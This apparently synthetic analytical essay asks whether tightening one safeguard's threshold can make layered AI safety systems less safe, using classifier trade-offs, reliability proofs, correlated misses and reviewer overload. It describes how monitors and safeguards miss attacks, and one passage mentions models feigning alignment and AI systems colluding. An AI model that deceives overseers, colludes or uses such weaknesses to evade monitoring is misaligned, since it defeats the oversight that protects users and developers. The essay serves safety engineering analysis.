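# Whether tightening one safeguard's threshold can make a layered AI safety system less safe

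## Layered safeguards, thresholds and the meaning of overall safety

A layered AI safety system is a set of protections, called safeguards or layers, around an AI model. Any one of them may stop a harmful event. Companies that run large language models use several safeguards because each one sometimes fails, and harm should be rarer if it takes several failures to cause it. Engineers use multiple barriers in chemical plants and reactors for the same reason, and call this defence in depth.

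Most safeguards act when a score crosses a threshold. For example, a small model might score how dangerous each request looks, and the system blocks requests that score high enough. Tightening the threshold makes the safeguard act on weaker signs of danger, so it catches more of the cases it is meant to catch. This does not necessarily make the whole system safer, because the cases it newly stops have to be handled elsewhere in the system, and that may change how the other safeguards work.

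### The path of a request

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one of the most complete sets of layered safeguards in use. The layers are, roughly in order, an input classifier, the model's trained refusals, an output classifier or monitor and, in a few cases, human review and action against the account.

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories. OpenAI's fastest classifier checks only whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It passes those that do to a slower model, which identifies the kind of threat and blocks high-risk responses. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Claude Fable 5 model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, these also check files, stored memory and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger one. When a classifier is triggered,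 the request usually goes to a less capable fallback model, which answers in place of the main one. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead.

The model itself may refuse a request. Astra is trained to decline requests that OpenAI's policies disallow. OpenAI also trained it to apply a stricter refusal boundary, which the company switches on for accounts it considers higher risk. Training can move the boundary, but nobody sets it as a numerical threshold.

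If the model starts to answer, further classifiers monitor its activations, the numbers the network computes while producing text. When the classifiers suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops showing the answer to the user while a separate check runs, then either blocks the rest or resumes. Another monitor reviews the model's written reasoning and actions for signs that it is acting outside its user's instructions. This monitor can pause the conversation, end it, or alert a customer's security team. It runs while the model works, and OpenAI concedes that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

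Human review and account action come last and concern a person's record more than any single request. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may get deeper automated review and sometimes manual review. OpenAI may then add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, or restrict, suspend or ban the account.

A safeguard that acts may block, divert, hold or alert, and most of these actions pass the case to another system or person. Even a block does not always end the case, because the user may retry. The same Anthropic help page tells users who switch back to Fable 5 after a fallback that editing the message before retrying often helps.

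The order of the layers also affects what anyone can learn about them. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a small study of a filter called Jev, sorts test prompts into four outcomes: the filter blocks the prompt, the model refuses it, the filter blocks the answer, or the user gets the answer. The filter has two thresholds. Above the upper one, it rejects the prompt immediately. Between the two, it lets the model answer and then checks the answer. The filter rejected 517 prompts from a set of harmful requests at the input, but we can't tell from that count alone how many the model would have refused anyway.

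### What a threshold trades

A detector can make two mistakes: failing to act on a harmful case (a miss) and acting on a harmless one (a false alarm). Developers commonly choose a false-alarm rate first and set the threshold to match, which then determines the miss rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds for several of their detectors so that each flagged 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Harmful and harmless cases overlap in score, so a lower threshold flags more of both, and no threshold eliminates both mistakes.

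A detector's ability to rank cases can greatly overstate how well it works at a threshold a developer could accept. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, separate ranking quality, which is whether harmful prompts tend to score above harmless ones, from the quality of decisions at such a threshold. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested a detector called WildGuard on harmful requests in indirect wording. It scored a harmful request above a harmless one about 96% of the time, but flagged 54% of the harmful requests when the threshold was set at 1% false alarms.

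The problem is worse when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a layered system receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Tightening its input classifier's threshold raises the share of harmful requests it flags from 80% to 95%, and the share of harmless requests it flags from 1% to 5%.

| Per day | Loose threshold | Tight threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests flagged | 80 | 95 |
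| Harmful requests missed | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,999 | 49,995 |
| All flags | 10,079 | 50,090 |
| Harmful share of flags | 1 in 126 | 1 in 527 |

The two settings produce about 10,080 and 50,090 flags, almost all of them false alarms. The detector is not especially bad, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by nearly ten thousand to one, so flagging even 1% of the harmless ones produces far more false alarms than correct flags. In general, if a fraction *b* of requests is harmful (the base rate), and the detector flags a fraction *d* of harmful requests and *f* of harmless ones, the fraction of flagged requests that are harmful is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is tiny, this fraction depends mainly on *f*.

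Tightening stops 15 more harmful requests and 39,996 more harmless ones, so only about 1 in 2,667 of the additional flags is harmful, a lower rate than the averages in the table. That rate, rather than the 1 in 527, is the relevant one for deciding whether to tighten.

Whether a 5% flag rate is realistic depends on what a flag leads to. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in shadow on a month of real traffic, a low-compute first-stage detector passed about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal, or around 110 escalations for every refusal flag. So many false alarms are workable at the first stage because a flag there only triggers a second check. If every flag meant a refusal, 5% would be a high rate. Benign prompts dominate real traffic, as Akinrele and Gowda point out, and even modest false-alarm rates can make a safeguard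 unusable.

### Three changes that go by the name of tightening

The simplest way to tighten a safeguard is to change its detector's threshold and leave the detector itself unchanged. The detector then flags everything it flagged before and some further cases, so it cannot miss more cases or raise fewer false alarms than before.

A developer can also widen the category that the detector covers, for instance from weapons-related virology to most of biology. A flag on a question about vaccine design would then count as a correct detection instead of a false alarm, so error rates from before and after the change do not measure the same thing.

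Retraining replaces the detector with one that assigns new scores and may not flag every case the old one flagged. Both error rates may improve, or both may get worse.

In practice, these changes are mixed together. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a loosening. The company launched Fable 5 with a very wide blocked category that covered almost all biology queries. It then rewrote the rules defining that category, retrained the classifier on new data and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. Anthropic's diagram shows all this as a single boundary sliding along a line from benign to harmful content, which fits a moved threshold better than it fits what the company did. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but this is weaker than the guarantee that comes with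 moving a threshold on an unchanged detector.

The same diagram includes what Anthropic calls a safety margin, a band of very likely benign content that the classifier blocks on purpose. Engineers use "margin" to mean the distance between the value at which a safeguard acts and the value at which they expect damage. They can measure that distance in units of temperature or pressure, but it is much harder to say how wide a band of biology questions is.

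Comparisons between products are ambiguous in the same way. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested safeguarded versions of two OpenAI models. According to OpenAI, refusals of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse rose from 66.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 82.9% with Astra, while the share of benign requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. The comparison cannot show what moving one threshold would do, because the models, their training and some of their safeguards differ. The results still look like those of a tightened threshold, and the false-alarm figures are close to those of the invented stack.

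Tightening a threshold is the clearest test of the general question because it cannot increase the safeguard's own misses. If even this change can make the system less safe, then widening or retraining a safeguard almost certainly can too.

### What "safer" refers to

In the hypothetical stack, tightening the threshold cuts the classifier's miss rate from 20% to 5%. This makes the safeguard safer in one sense, because it detects more of the harmful requests it receives.

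A developer usually cares more about the probability of some named accident, for example that a user obtains working instructions for making a known pathogen. For that to happen, every layer in the way has to miss. False alarms combine in the opposite manner, since one layer is enough to raise one. If two layers miss with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both miss the same case is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

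where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this identity to show what the usual case for stacking assumes, namely that ρ is zero and the miss rates simply multiply.

Safeguards often do not fail independently. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards for AI agents on 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. A judge combined with a layer of fixed text-matching rules came close to the rate that independence predicts. Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud computing to the rule layer, which is a widening in the terms above. The layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, a 20% relative improvement. Yet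 when Yang placed the layer behind any three of the judges, the stack let through exactly the same harmful actions as before. No attacker adapted to the safeguards in these tests, so the result may not hold against one who does.

Karne's experiments suggest how this can happen. At a 1% false-alarm rate, text detectors were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch an indirectly worded request if the model refused it as if the model answered it. Tightening the thresholds, which raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 10%, lowered the average ratio from 3.5 to 1.7, but even at 10% the detectors missed more than a third of the requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. If the model in the invented stack would have refused 12 of the 15 newly caught harmful requests anyway, the tight threshold prevents only 3 harmful answers a day.

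Measuring overall safety also requires deciding what counts as stopping a case. Some of the layers in Yang's study could send an action to a human reviewer, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether this was counted as a catch or a miss. Counting it as a catch assumes that the reviewer will decide correctly.

Overall safety, in the broadest sense, is measured by expected harm, the sum of each possible failure's probability multiplied by the damage it would do. A lower total means a safer system. Measuring one kind of accident isn't enough to determine this total. OpenAI's cyber scenarios, for example, include self-spreading attack software, disruption of critical infrastructure and a major intrusion into financial systems, and it treats harmful action by the model itself as a separate pathway.

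Most false alarms are merely annoying, but some reduce safety and should be included in the sum too. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If a security team cannot finish a repair, the flaw stays open for longer. Reactor engineers face a similar problem, since an unnecessary automatic shutdown, or trip, can itself put demands on the plant. A conservative assumption errs towards overestimating the danger from one stated kind of failure. Anthropic tells developers that Fable 5's safeguards are "deliberately conservative", which is true for misuse but not necessarily for delayed repairs.

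One also cannot reliably predict a stack's false alarm rate from its parts. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate measurements that their seven-layer stack would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but the assembled stack refused 83%.

Return to the invented stack. Suppose that the other layers would have let through a share *q* of the 15 newly stopped harmful requests, and that stopping one of those averts harm *h*. Suppose also that each of the 39,996 newly stopped harmless requests causes harm *c* on average, and let *D* be any further harm that arises because the other layers now work less well. Tightening lowers expected harm only if

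15*qh* > 39,996*c* + *D*.

This calculation assumes for now that *D* is zero. If the other layers would have caught none of the 15, tightening is worthwhile as long as a false alarm does less than about 1/2,666 of the harm that a real catch averts. If they would have caught 12, the limit is about 1/13,332. When the danger is a biological weapon, the average false alarm plausibly falls below both limits. Anthropic defended its very broad launch classifier on similar grounds, arguing that frustrating users was acceptable because misuse could be catastrophic.

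*D* is harder to dismiss. It is zero if each layer acts in the same way whatever the others do. In that case, for any accident that requires every layer to miss, the stack is what reliability theorists call a coherent system, in which improving one part can never turn a working system into a failed one. But if the flags all go to one team of reviewers, the team now has five times as many to read, and the 80 harmful requests that the classifier already caught wait in the same queue as the 15 new ones. If the reviewers used to catch all 80 and now overlook 15 of the 95, they catch the same number as before.

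## Proofs that a tighter threshold helps, and what they assume

If every flag from the invented stack's input classifier blocks the request automatically, there are no reviewers to overload, and tightening the classifier's threshold provably never lets more harmful requests through. The proof takes only a few lines, but it is harder to tell whether a real system meets the proof's assumptions.

### The basic proof

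Take a fixed collection of harmful requests and a stack of *n* safeguards. Let *M*₁ be the set of requests that the first safeguard misses, *M*₂ the set that the second misses, and so on. A request does harm exactly when every safeguard misses it, so the harmful outcomes are the requests that lie in all of these sets at once, which is their intersection:

*H* = *M*₁ ∩ *M*₂ ∩ … ∩ *M*ₙ.

A tighter threshold on the first safeguard still flags everything the old one flagged, so the safeguard's new miss set, *M*₁′, lies inside *M*₁. The other sets stay the same. Any request in the new intersection therefore belongs to *M*₁ and to all the other sets, which means it was already in *H*. So tightening the threshold cannot increase the number of harmful outcomes.

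In the invented stack, the classifier lets through 20 of the day's 100 harmful requests at the loose threshold and 5 at the tight one. If it is the only safeguard, harmful outcomes fall from 20 to 5. If the safeguards behind it let through 8 of the 20 at the loose threshold, at most 5 requests do harm at the tight one, all of them among the original 8.

The proof compares the two settings one request at a time, so it is stronger than a claim about averages. Expected harm from the whole collection of requests cannot rise, even if one harmful request is a million times worse than another. The safeguards also do not have to be independent. Even if they share every weakness, the requests that pass all of them after tightening are a subset of those that passed before.

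For harmless requests, the same reasoning shows that tightening one safeguard can never reduce the stack's false alarms. Any one safeguard can wrongly stop a request, so the stack's false alarms are the union of the harmless requests that each safeguard flags, and tightening a safeguard only adds to the requests it flags.

### Coherent systems

Reliability theorists had a general version of this argument by the early 1960s. Birnbaum, Esary and Saunders set out the theory in a 1961 paper on systems with many components, and Esary and Marshall (1963), in *System Structure and the Existence of a System Life*, restate its definitions briefly. They describe a system by a list **x** = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), where *x*ᵢ is 1 if component *i* is functioning and 0 if it has failed. A structure function φ takes this list and returns 1 if the system functions and 0 if it does not. The system is coherent if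 φ meets three conditions:

- φ = 1 when every component functions;
- φ = 0 when every component has failed;
- φ(**x**) ≥ φ(**y**) whenever each component does at least as well in **x** as in **y**.

The third condition is the important one here. For a stack that faces one harmful request, let *x*ᵢ be 1 if safeguard *i* acts on the request. The stack stops the request if at least one safeguard acts, so

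φ(**x**) = 1 − (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)…(1 − *x*ₙ).

Changing any *x*ᵢ from 0 to 1 cannot lower φ. Tightening the first threshold changes *x*₁ from 0 to 1 for the newly stopped harmful requests and changes nothing for the others.

These components have only two states, but a threshold has many settings. *Combinatorial Koszul Homology* (2008), a work of algebra with applications to reliability, covers components with several performance levels. It calls a system coherent if raising the level of any component never makes the system worse. Threshold settings ordered from loose to tight fit this definition if only harmful requests count. For harmless requests, a tighter setting is a lower level of performance, so describing tightening as an improvement assumes that only harmful requests matter.

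Coherence also has to be checked for each system. One way is to draw a fault tree, a diagram that uses logic gates to show which combinations of component failures make the system fail. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) uses a computer proof system to verify the conditions for trees made of AND and OR gates. A NOT gate breaks the third condition, because a working component can then contribute to a failure. The fault tree of an AI stack needs a NOT gate if a safeguard's action can lead to harm. For example, a classifier's flag might send a request to a fallback model that answers what the main model would have refused.

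A theorem of Esary and Marshall gives another way to recognise the problem. They say that a device has a life if it runs continuously until it fails and then stays failed, and they prove that a coherent system has a life if all its components do. So if a failed system starts working again because another of its components has broken, it is not coherent. The corresponding test for an AI stack is to switch off one safeguard and see whether the stack stops an attack that it previously let through.

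Alotaibi and Ahmed came close to observing this. One of their safeguards sends the model several slightly garbled copies of a prompt and returns an answer from the majority. The idea is that garbling breaks an attack, so the model will refuse most copies. Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 42 of 100 attack prompts developed against this safeguard when it was off, and to 53 when it was on. The difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09) and almost vanished on another set of prompts. The safeguard helped on Vicuna, a model with weaker safety training. The mechanism is a plausible source of incoherence, but these results are weak evidence of an actual case.

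### Lower ceilings and bounds on misses

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proves a similar result for a proposed AI control system that can respond to each request in five ways: answer normally, give a limited safe answer, refuse and redirect the user, send the case to internal review, or start a pre-authorised incident process. For each action *g*, the system estimates a catastrophic risk *K*(*g*), the highest expected loss over a range of plausible probabilities. It rules out every action whose risk exceeds a ceiling κ, then chooses the remaining action with the lowest secondary loss, which covers wrongful denials, privacy intrusion, reviewers' workload and delay. If every action exceeds the ceiling, it chooses the one with the lowest *K*(*g*).

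Eslamimehr's threshold-monotonicity result is that lowering the ceiling κ can only shrink the set of allowed actions, because any action under the lower ceiling is also under the higher one. The result covers which actions the system may take, but total harm depends on which of them it takes.

Under the selection rule, lowering the ceiling cannot raise the estimated catastrophic risk of the chosen action. If the old choice is still allowed, it still has the lowest secondary loss, so the system keeps it. If it is no longer allowed, its replacement either falls under a ceiling that the old choice exceeded or has the lowest *K* of all. Similar reasoning shows that the chosen action's secondary loss cannot fall. The proof does not establish whether the two combined rise or fall, because that depends on the size of each change.

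*K* is also only an estimate. If the system assigns the same risk to "send to review" however long the queue is, it would choose review more often under a lower ceiling, and its estimate would not reflect that the reviews had become worse. The settings that decide which uncertain cases go to review have the same monotone effect. Eslamimehr shows that relaxing them can only shrink the set of reviewed cases, so tightening them can only enlarge it.

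The paper also gives upper bounds on how often a whole stack misses. It assumes that harm requires every detector to miss, and that detector *j* misses a catastrophic case with probability at most ε*ⱼ*. The probability that they all miss is then at most the smallest ε*ⱼ*, whether or not the misses are independent, because the best detector has to miss too. If the misses are independent, the product of the rates is a sharper bound.

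Eslamimehr adds a case between these two. With probability at most γ, some common cause degrades the detectors together, and the bound allows for all of them missing. Otherwise they miss independently. The bound is then

γ + (1 − γ) × (the product of the ε*ⱼ*),

where the ε*ⱼ* now refer to normal conditions. Shared training data, base models, policy categories or infrastructure could all supply the common cause.

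Suppose the invented stack has a second safeguard that misses 10% of harmful requests, and let γ be 1%. The bounds are as follows.

| Assumption about joint misses | Loose threshold | Tight threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10% | 5% |
| Independent except for a 1% common cause | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Independent | 2% | 0.5% |

Tightening lowers all three figures, but with a 1% common cause, no threshold on the first safeguard can bring the middle bound below 1%. A developer who must show a joint miss rate under 0.1% would have to reduce the common cause. Eslamimehr uses this to argue for safeguards that come from different vendors and are trained on different data.

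A bound can also stay the same when the rate it limits falls. If the second safeguard missed only 3% of harmful requests, the bound in the first row would be 3% at both thresholds, although tightening might still stop some requests that the second safeguard misses. The bounds are only as accurate as the miss rates a developer puts into them, which Eslamimehr treats as quantities to measure.

### When safeguards miss the same cases

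The gain from tightening is the number of newly stopped harmful requests that all the other safeguards would have missed. Correlation between the safeguards can change this number, even reduce it to zero, but cannot make it negative.

Even if the second safeguard always misses 10 of the 100 harmful requests, which 10 it misses can have a surprising effect on size.

| Requests the second safeguard misses | Both miss, loose | Both miss, tight | Harms prevented |
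|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spread evenly (independent misses) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 of the 15 newly stopped requests | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The 5 the classifier still misses, and 5 it always caught | 5 | 5 | 0 |

At the loose threshold, the misses are positively correlated in both the second and third rows. Yet tightening prevents far more harm than it would under independence in the second row, and none in the third. The benefit depends on whether the new threshold catches the cases that the other safeguard misses, which cannot be inferred from a correlation measured at the old threshold. In the third row, the correlation rises from 0.25 at the loose threshold to 0.69 at the tight one. A developer who assumed it would stay at 0.25 would expect joint misses to fall from 5 to about 2.1, but they would stay at 5.

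Safeguards may miss the same cases simply because some cases are hard for all of them. Eckhardt and Lee modelled this in 1985 for software that separate teams write to the same specification. Their difficulty function θ(*x*) is the probability that a randomly chosen version of the program fails on input *x*. Even if the teams work independently, two versions both fail on a random input with probability

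E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The variance term is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose each of two safeguards misses 5% of 80 easy harmful requests and 80% of 20 hard ones, so each misses 20 of the 100 on average. If their misses were independent over the whole set, 4 requests would get past both on average, but the model gives 13, almost all of them hard.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions developed by different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The joint failure probability becomes E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B). The covariance can be negative if what is hard for one method is easy for the other, and both versions then fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Tightening safeguard A lowers its difficulty function from θ_A to θ_A′ on some requests and raises it on none, so the joint failure probability falls by E[(θ_A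 − θ_A′)θ_B]. No term in this average can be negative. The reduction is large where the tighter threshold catches requests that are hard for B.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure how much of this overlap comes from the safeguards and how much from the cases. They put seven safeguards around two open-weight models, ran an automated attack against each safeguard separately on 100 harmful tasks, and repeated everything three times. On Vicuna, excluding pairs with the strongest safeguard, the correlations between two safeguards' failures across tasks ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. When they ran the attack twice on the model with no safeguards, the two runs succeeded on much the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards stood out clearly from this baseline, so the correlations are not clear evidence that the safeguards share a weakness.

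Controlling for how easily each task succeeded against the unprotected model reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171. This 71% drop is roughly what Eckhardt and Lee's account predicts. On Llama-2 the drop was only 34%, so the importance of difficulty depends on the model. Each safeguard was also tested on prompts tailored to it, so these correlations show which tasks are vulnerable, not whether two safeguards miss the same prompt.

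In a test on Vicuna that gave all seven safeguards the same 800 attack prompts, four of the safeguards blocked only 0, 0, 7 and 30 prompts. These four mostly missed the same prompts because they hardly ever acted. Tightening their thresholds may not help, as one of the four shows. It is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and it blocks prompts that score above −5.2. That threshold already blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts. In the attack directed at the probe, none of the 300 resulting prompts scored higher than −10.5. Lowering the threshold by another five points would stop none of them, so the proof's guarantee holds here only in its weakest form, with a gain of zero.

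Methods for training safer models may also fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven alignment techniques across seven failure modes, the conditions under which a technique might fail to provide safety. These include sudden jumps in capability, models that only pretend to share their developers' goals, and collusion between AI systems. Three of the techniques require few extra resources to add to current training: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Dung and Mai judge that these three share five of the seven failure modes, and that dangerous generalisation from alignment training threatens six of the seven techniques. Debate between AI systems and direct intervention on a model's internal representations overlap much less. In Dung and Mai's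 table, dangerous generalisation is the only failure mode these two clearly share.

These are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai describe them as exploratory. Their text and table also disagree on three of the 49 entries. Most of the techniques have no threshold to tighten, so the comparison is only indirectly relevant, in that it suggests where the rest of a stack is likely to be weak. Dung and Mai calculate that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten cases if they were perfectly correlated. With perfect correlation, a threshold change that removed some of the shared failures from one safeguard would remove them from the whole stack.

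### The five assumptions

The proof relies on the following five assumptions, none of which concerns correlation. If one fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but showing that tightening does harm requires a model of what happens when that assumption fails.

1. **Acting is itself harmless.** The proof treats every stopped request as safe. If blocking, diverting or delaying a request can cause damage, then the harmful outcomes include some cases on which a safeguard acted, and tightening adds to those. In the invented stack it adds 39,996 harmless requests a day to the cases on which the classifier acts.

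2. **The other safeguards behave as before.** The sets *M*₂ to *M*ₙ have to stay fixed while *M*₁ shrinks. A reviewer with a longer queue violates this, and so can software. Some of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards change the text or the model state that others depend on, which helps explain why their assembled stack refused more harmless prompts than separate measurements had predicted. The authors also attacked a six-layer stack, which failed on 57.3% of harmful tasks where separate measurements had predicted 47.3%, and they attribute this gap to interactions as well. Luck in the attack may explain much of it. Two safeguards that did nothing, each failing in 74% of separate attacks with a correlation of 0.62, would appear to fail together only 67% of the time, yet a stack of the two would still fail 74% of the time. That difference of seven points is about what the authors found for pairs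 of safeguards.

3. **The mix and number of dangerous cases stay the same.** The proof compares two settings on one fixed collection of requests. If blocked users retry and the number of harmful requests rises from 100 to 400 a day, a 5% miss rate lets through 20, as many as before tightening. A change in the kind of request can matter even more. Alotaibi and Ahmed's strongest safeguard let through 3% of attacks from one automated method and 19% from another, so a tighter threshold that pushed attackers from the first method to the second could lose more than it gained.

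4. **Every route to harm is in the model.** *H* contains only harm that passes through this stack. Eslamimehr's threat model, for example, leaves out theft of the model's weights, tampering during training and manipulation of authorised staff. Leaving out a route does not affect the comparison if tightening has no influence on it. The omission matters if tightening makes that route more likely, as it would if frustrated users moved to a less protected model elsewhere.

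5. **The new alarm set contains the old one.** This holds when a developer moves the threshold on an unchanged detector, and it can fail when the developer retrains the detector. It can also fail if the detector's scores vary from run to run. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to grade answers, at the setting meant to remove randomness, and its verdict still changed in 4.7% of repeated pairs. If a safeguard relies on a judge of this kind, a request that it flagged yesterday may pass today under a tighter threshold. Tightening would still reduce misses on average, but the guarantee would no longer hold for each request.

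## Models in which a tighter threshold does harm

If blocking a harmless request can cause damage, a safeguard has a best threshold, and tightening it past that point raises expected harm. Swets, Dawes and Monahan give the condition for this threshold in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000) and apply it to yes-or-no diagnoses, such as whether a patient has cancer or an aircraft wing has a crack. They call a threshold "lenient" if it needs little evidence for a positive decision, which for a safeguard is a tight threshold. They credit the condition to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox on detecting electronic signals.

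### The best threshold when false alarms do damage

Suppose again that a fraction *b* of requests is harmful, and that a classifier flags a fraction *d* of the harmful requests and *f* of the harmless ones. If a miss does harm *h* and a false alarm does harm *c*, the expected harm per request is

*b*(1 − *d*)*h* + (1 − *b*)*fc*.

A slightly tighter threshold raises *d* by Δ*d* and *f* by Δ*f*. This lowers expected harm only if *bh*Δ*d* is greater than (1 − *b*)*c*Δ*f*, or equivalently if

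Δ*d*/Δ*f* > ((1 − *b*)/*b*) × (*c*/*h*).

The left side is the likelihood ratio of the newly stopped cases. It measures how much more often a harmful request scores between the old and new thresholds than a harmless one does. The right side multiplies the odds against a request being harmful by the relative harm of a false alarm. The two sides are equal at the best threshold. If higher scores are always stronger evidence of harm, the likelihood ratio falls steadily as the threshold tightens, so tightening reduces expected harm until the best threshold is reached and increases it after that.

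Swets and his co-authors illustrate the trade-off between detection and false alarms with mammograms. Suppose a radiologist acts when the probability of cancer is at least 5%, and so finds 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 20 of 100 healthy women. Acting at 2% finds 95 cancers but alarms 50 healthy women. The detection rate rises by 15 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 30, a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If 1 in 100 of the women screened had cancer, the lower threshold would be worthwhile only if a false alarm did less than 1/198 of the harm of a missed cancer.

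The invented stack needs a third setting to show both sides of the best threshold. Suppose this very tight setting flags 98% of harmful requests and 15% of harmless ones, and a false alarm does 1/10,000 as much harm as a miss.

| Threshold | Misses per day | False alarms per day | Expected harm, in misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loose | 20 | 9,999 | 21.0 |
| Tight | 5 | 49,995 | 10.0 |
| Very tight | 2 | 149,985 | 17.0 |

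The first step halves the expected harm. The second prevents 3 more misses, but the 99,990 additional false alarms do as much harm as 10 misses.

These figures treat the classifier as the only safeguard. If the layers behind it would have stopped 12 of the 15 harmful requests that the first step catches, that step prevents only 3 misses and adds harm equivalent to 4. A threshold that is right for a classifier on its own can therefore be too tight when the classifier has other layers behind it.

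To tell whether a system is past its best threshold, a developer needs the likelihood ratio of the newly stopped cases and the harm done by a false alarm, *c*. The developer can get the ratio by estimating Δ*d* from test attacks and Δ*f* from ordinary traffic. This is more practical than labelling a random sample of newly stopped requests, since 10,000 of them would contain about four harmful ones. Estimating *c* requires following up with people whose harmless requests the classifier stopped, for example to find out how much the block delayed a security team's repair.

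### Reviewers who cannot read every flag

Even if false alarms do no direct damage, they can use up the time reviewers need to find harmful requests. Suppose the classifier sends each flagged request to reviewers, who can read 12,000 a day and recognise 90% of the harmful ones they read. They read in random order, and at the end of the day the system answers any flagged requests they have not read.

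The loose threshold produces 10,079 flags. The reviewers read them all and catch 72 of the 80 harmful requests among them. The tight threshold produces 50,090 flags, and the reviewers read only 24% of them. That sample contains about 23 of the 95 flagged harmful requests, and the reviewers catch about 20. Tightening the threshold therefore raises the number of harmful requests that get through from 28 a day to about 80.

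In general, if *H* of *N* flags are harmful, and reviewers can read *K* flags and recognise a fraction *r* of the harmful ones, they catch

*rH* × min(1, *K*/*N*).

Once the flags exceed capacity, this becomes *rK* × (*H*/*N*), so the number of harmful cases caught depends only on what fraction of flags is harmful. Tightening lowers that fraction whenever the newly flagged cases are less often harmful than those already flagged. The best threshold in this model therefore produces exactly 12,000 flags.

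The loss comes from the reading order and the release rule together, and changing either one removes it.

| Threshold and review rule | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests held unread |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loose, all flags read | 72 | 28 | 0 |
| Tight, random order, unread flags released | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Tight, highest scores first, unread flags released | at least 72 | at most 28 | 0 |
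| Tight, random order, unread flags held | 93 | 7 | 38,018 |

If reviewers start with the highest scores, they first read the 10,079 requests that the loose threshold would have flagged, and then have time for 1,921 of the new ones. They cannot do worse than before if the detector has not changed and they work just as carefully.

Holding unread flags stops even more harmful requests, but reviewers fall behind by 38,090 flags a day. For most users a hold therefore amounts to a block, so false alarms again do harm. Compared with the loose threshold, holding prevents about 21 harmful answers a day and is worthwhile only if blocking a harmless request does less than about 1/1,830 as much harm as a harmful answer.

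Reviewers might instead skim all 50,090 flags. Tightening would then increase the number caught only if the reviewers still recognised more than 76% of the harmful requests.

A developer can check whether this model applies by comparing the number of flags with the number reviewers read, and finding out what happens to the rest. The developer can also measure the loss directly by planting known harmful requests in the queue at each threshold and counting the ones reviewers miss. An automated reviewer with a fixed computing budget can run out of capacity in the same way.

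### People who discount alarms

In the models so far, reviewers respond to a flag the same way no matter how often flags are wrong. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, study a person working alongside an automated monitor, as in a cockpit or a power plant's control room. The monitor raises an alarm, and the person checks the data and decides what to do. In their model, both receive noisy information about the same process, and their errors are partly correlated.

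Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the automated monitor the best balance of detections and false alarms, but Sorkin and Woods find that this setting does not give the best performance for the operator and monitor together. Their joint performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the operator's own strategy, and Sorkin and Woods argue that designers could gain a lot by accounting for the operator's workload. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, cite the same analysis as showing that the operator and monitor together can outperform the operator alone only when the monitor's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

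A simplified version with the invented stack shows how the two optima can differ. Suppose a false alarm now does 1/1,000 of the harm of a miss. If the classifier automatically blocks every request it flags, the expected harm equals about 30 misses at the loose threshold and 55 at the tight one, so the loose one is better. Suppose instead that reviewers read every flagged request, stop 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly stop 2% of the harmless ones. The expected harm is then about 28 misses at the loose threshold and 15.5 at the tight one, so the tight one is better, because the reviewers dismiss nearly all the false alarms.

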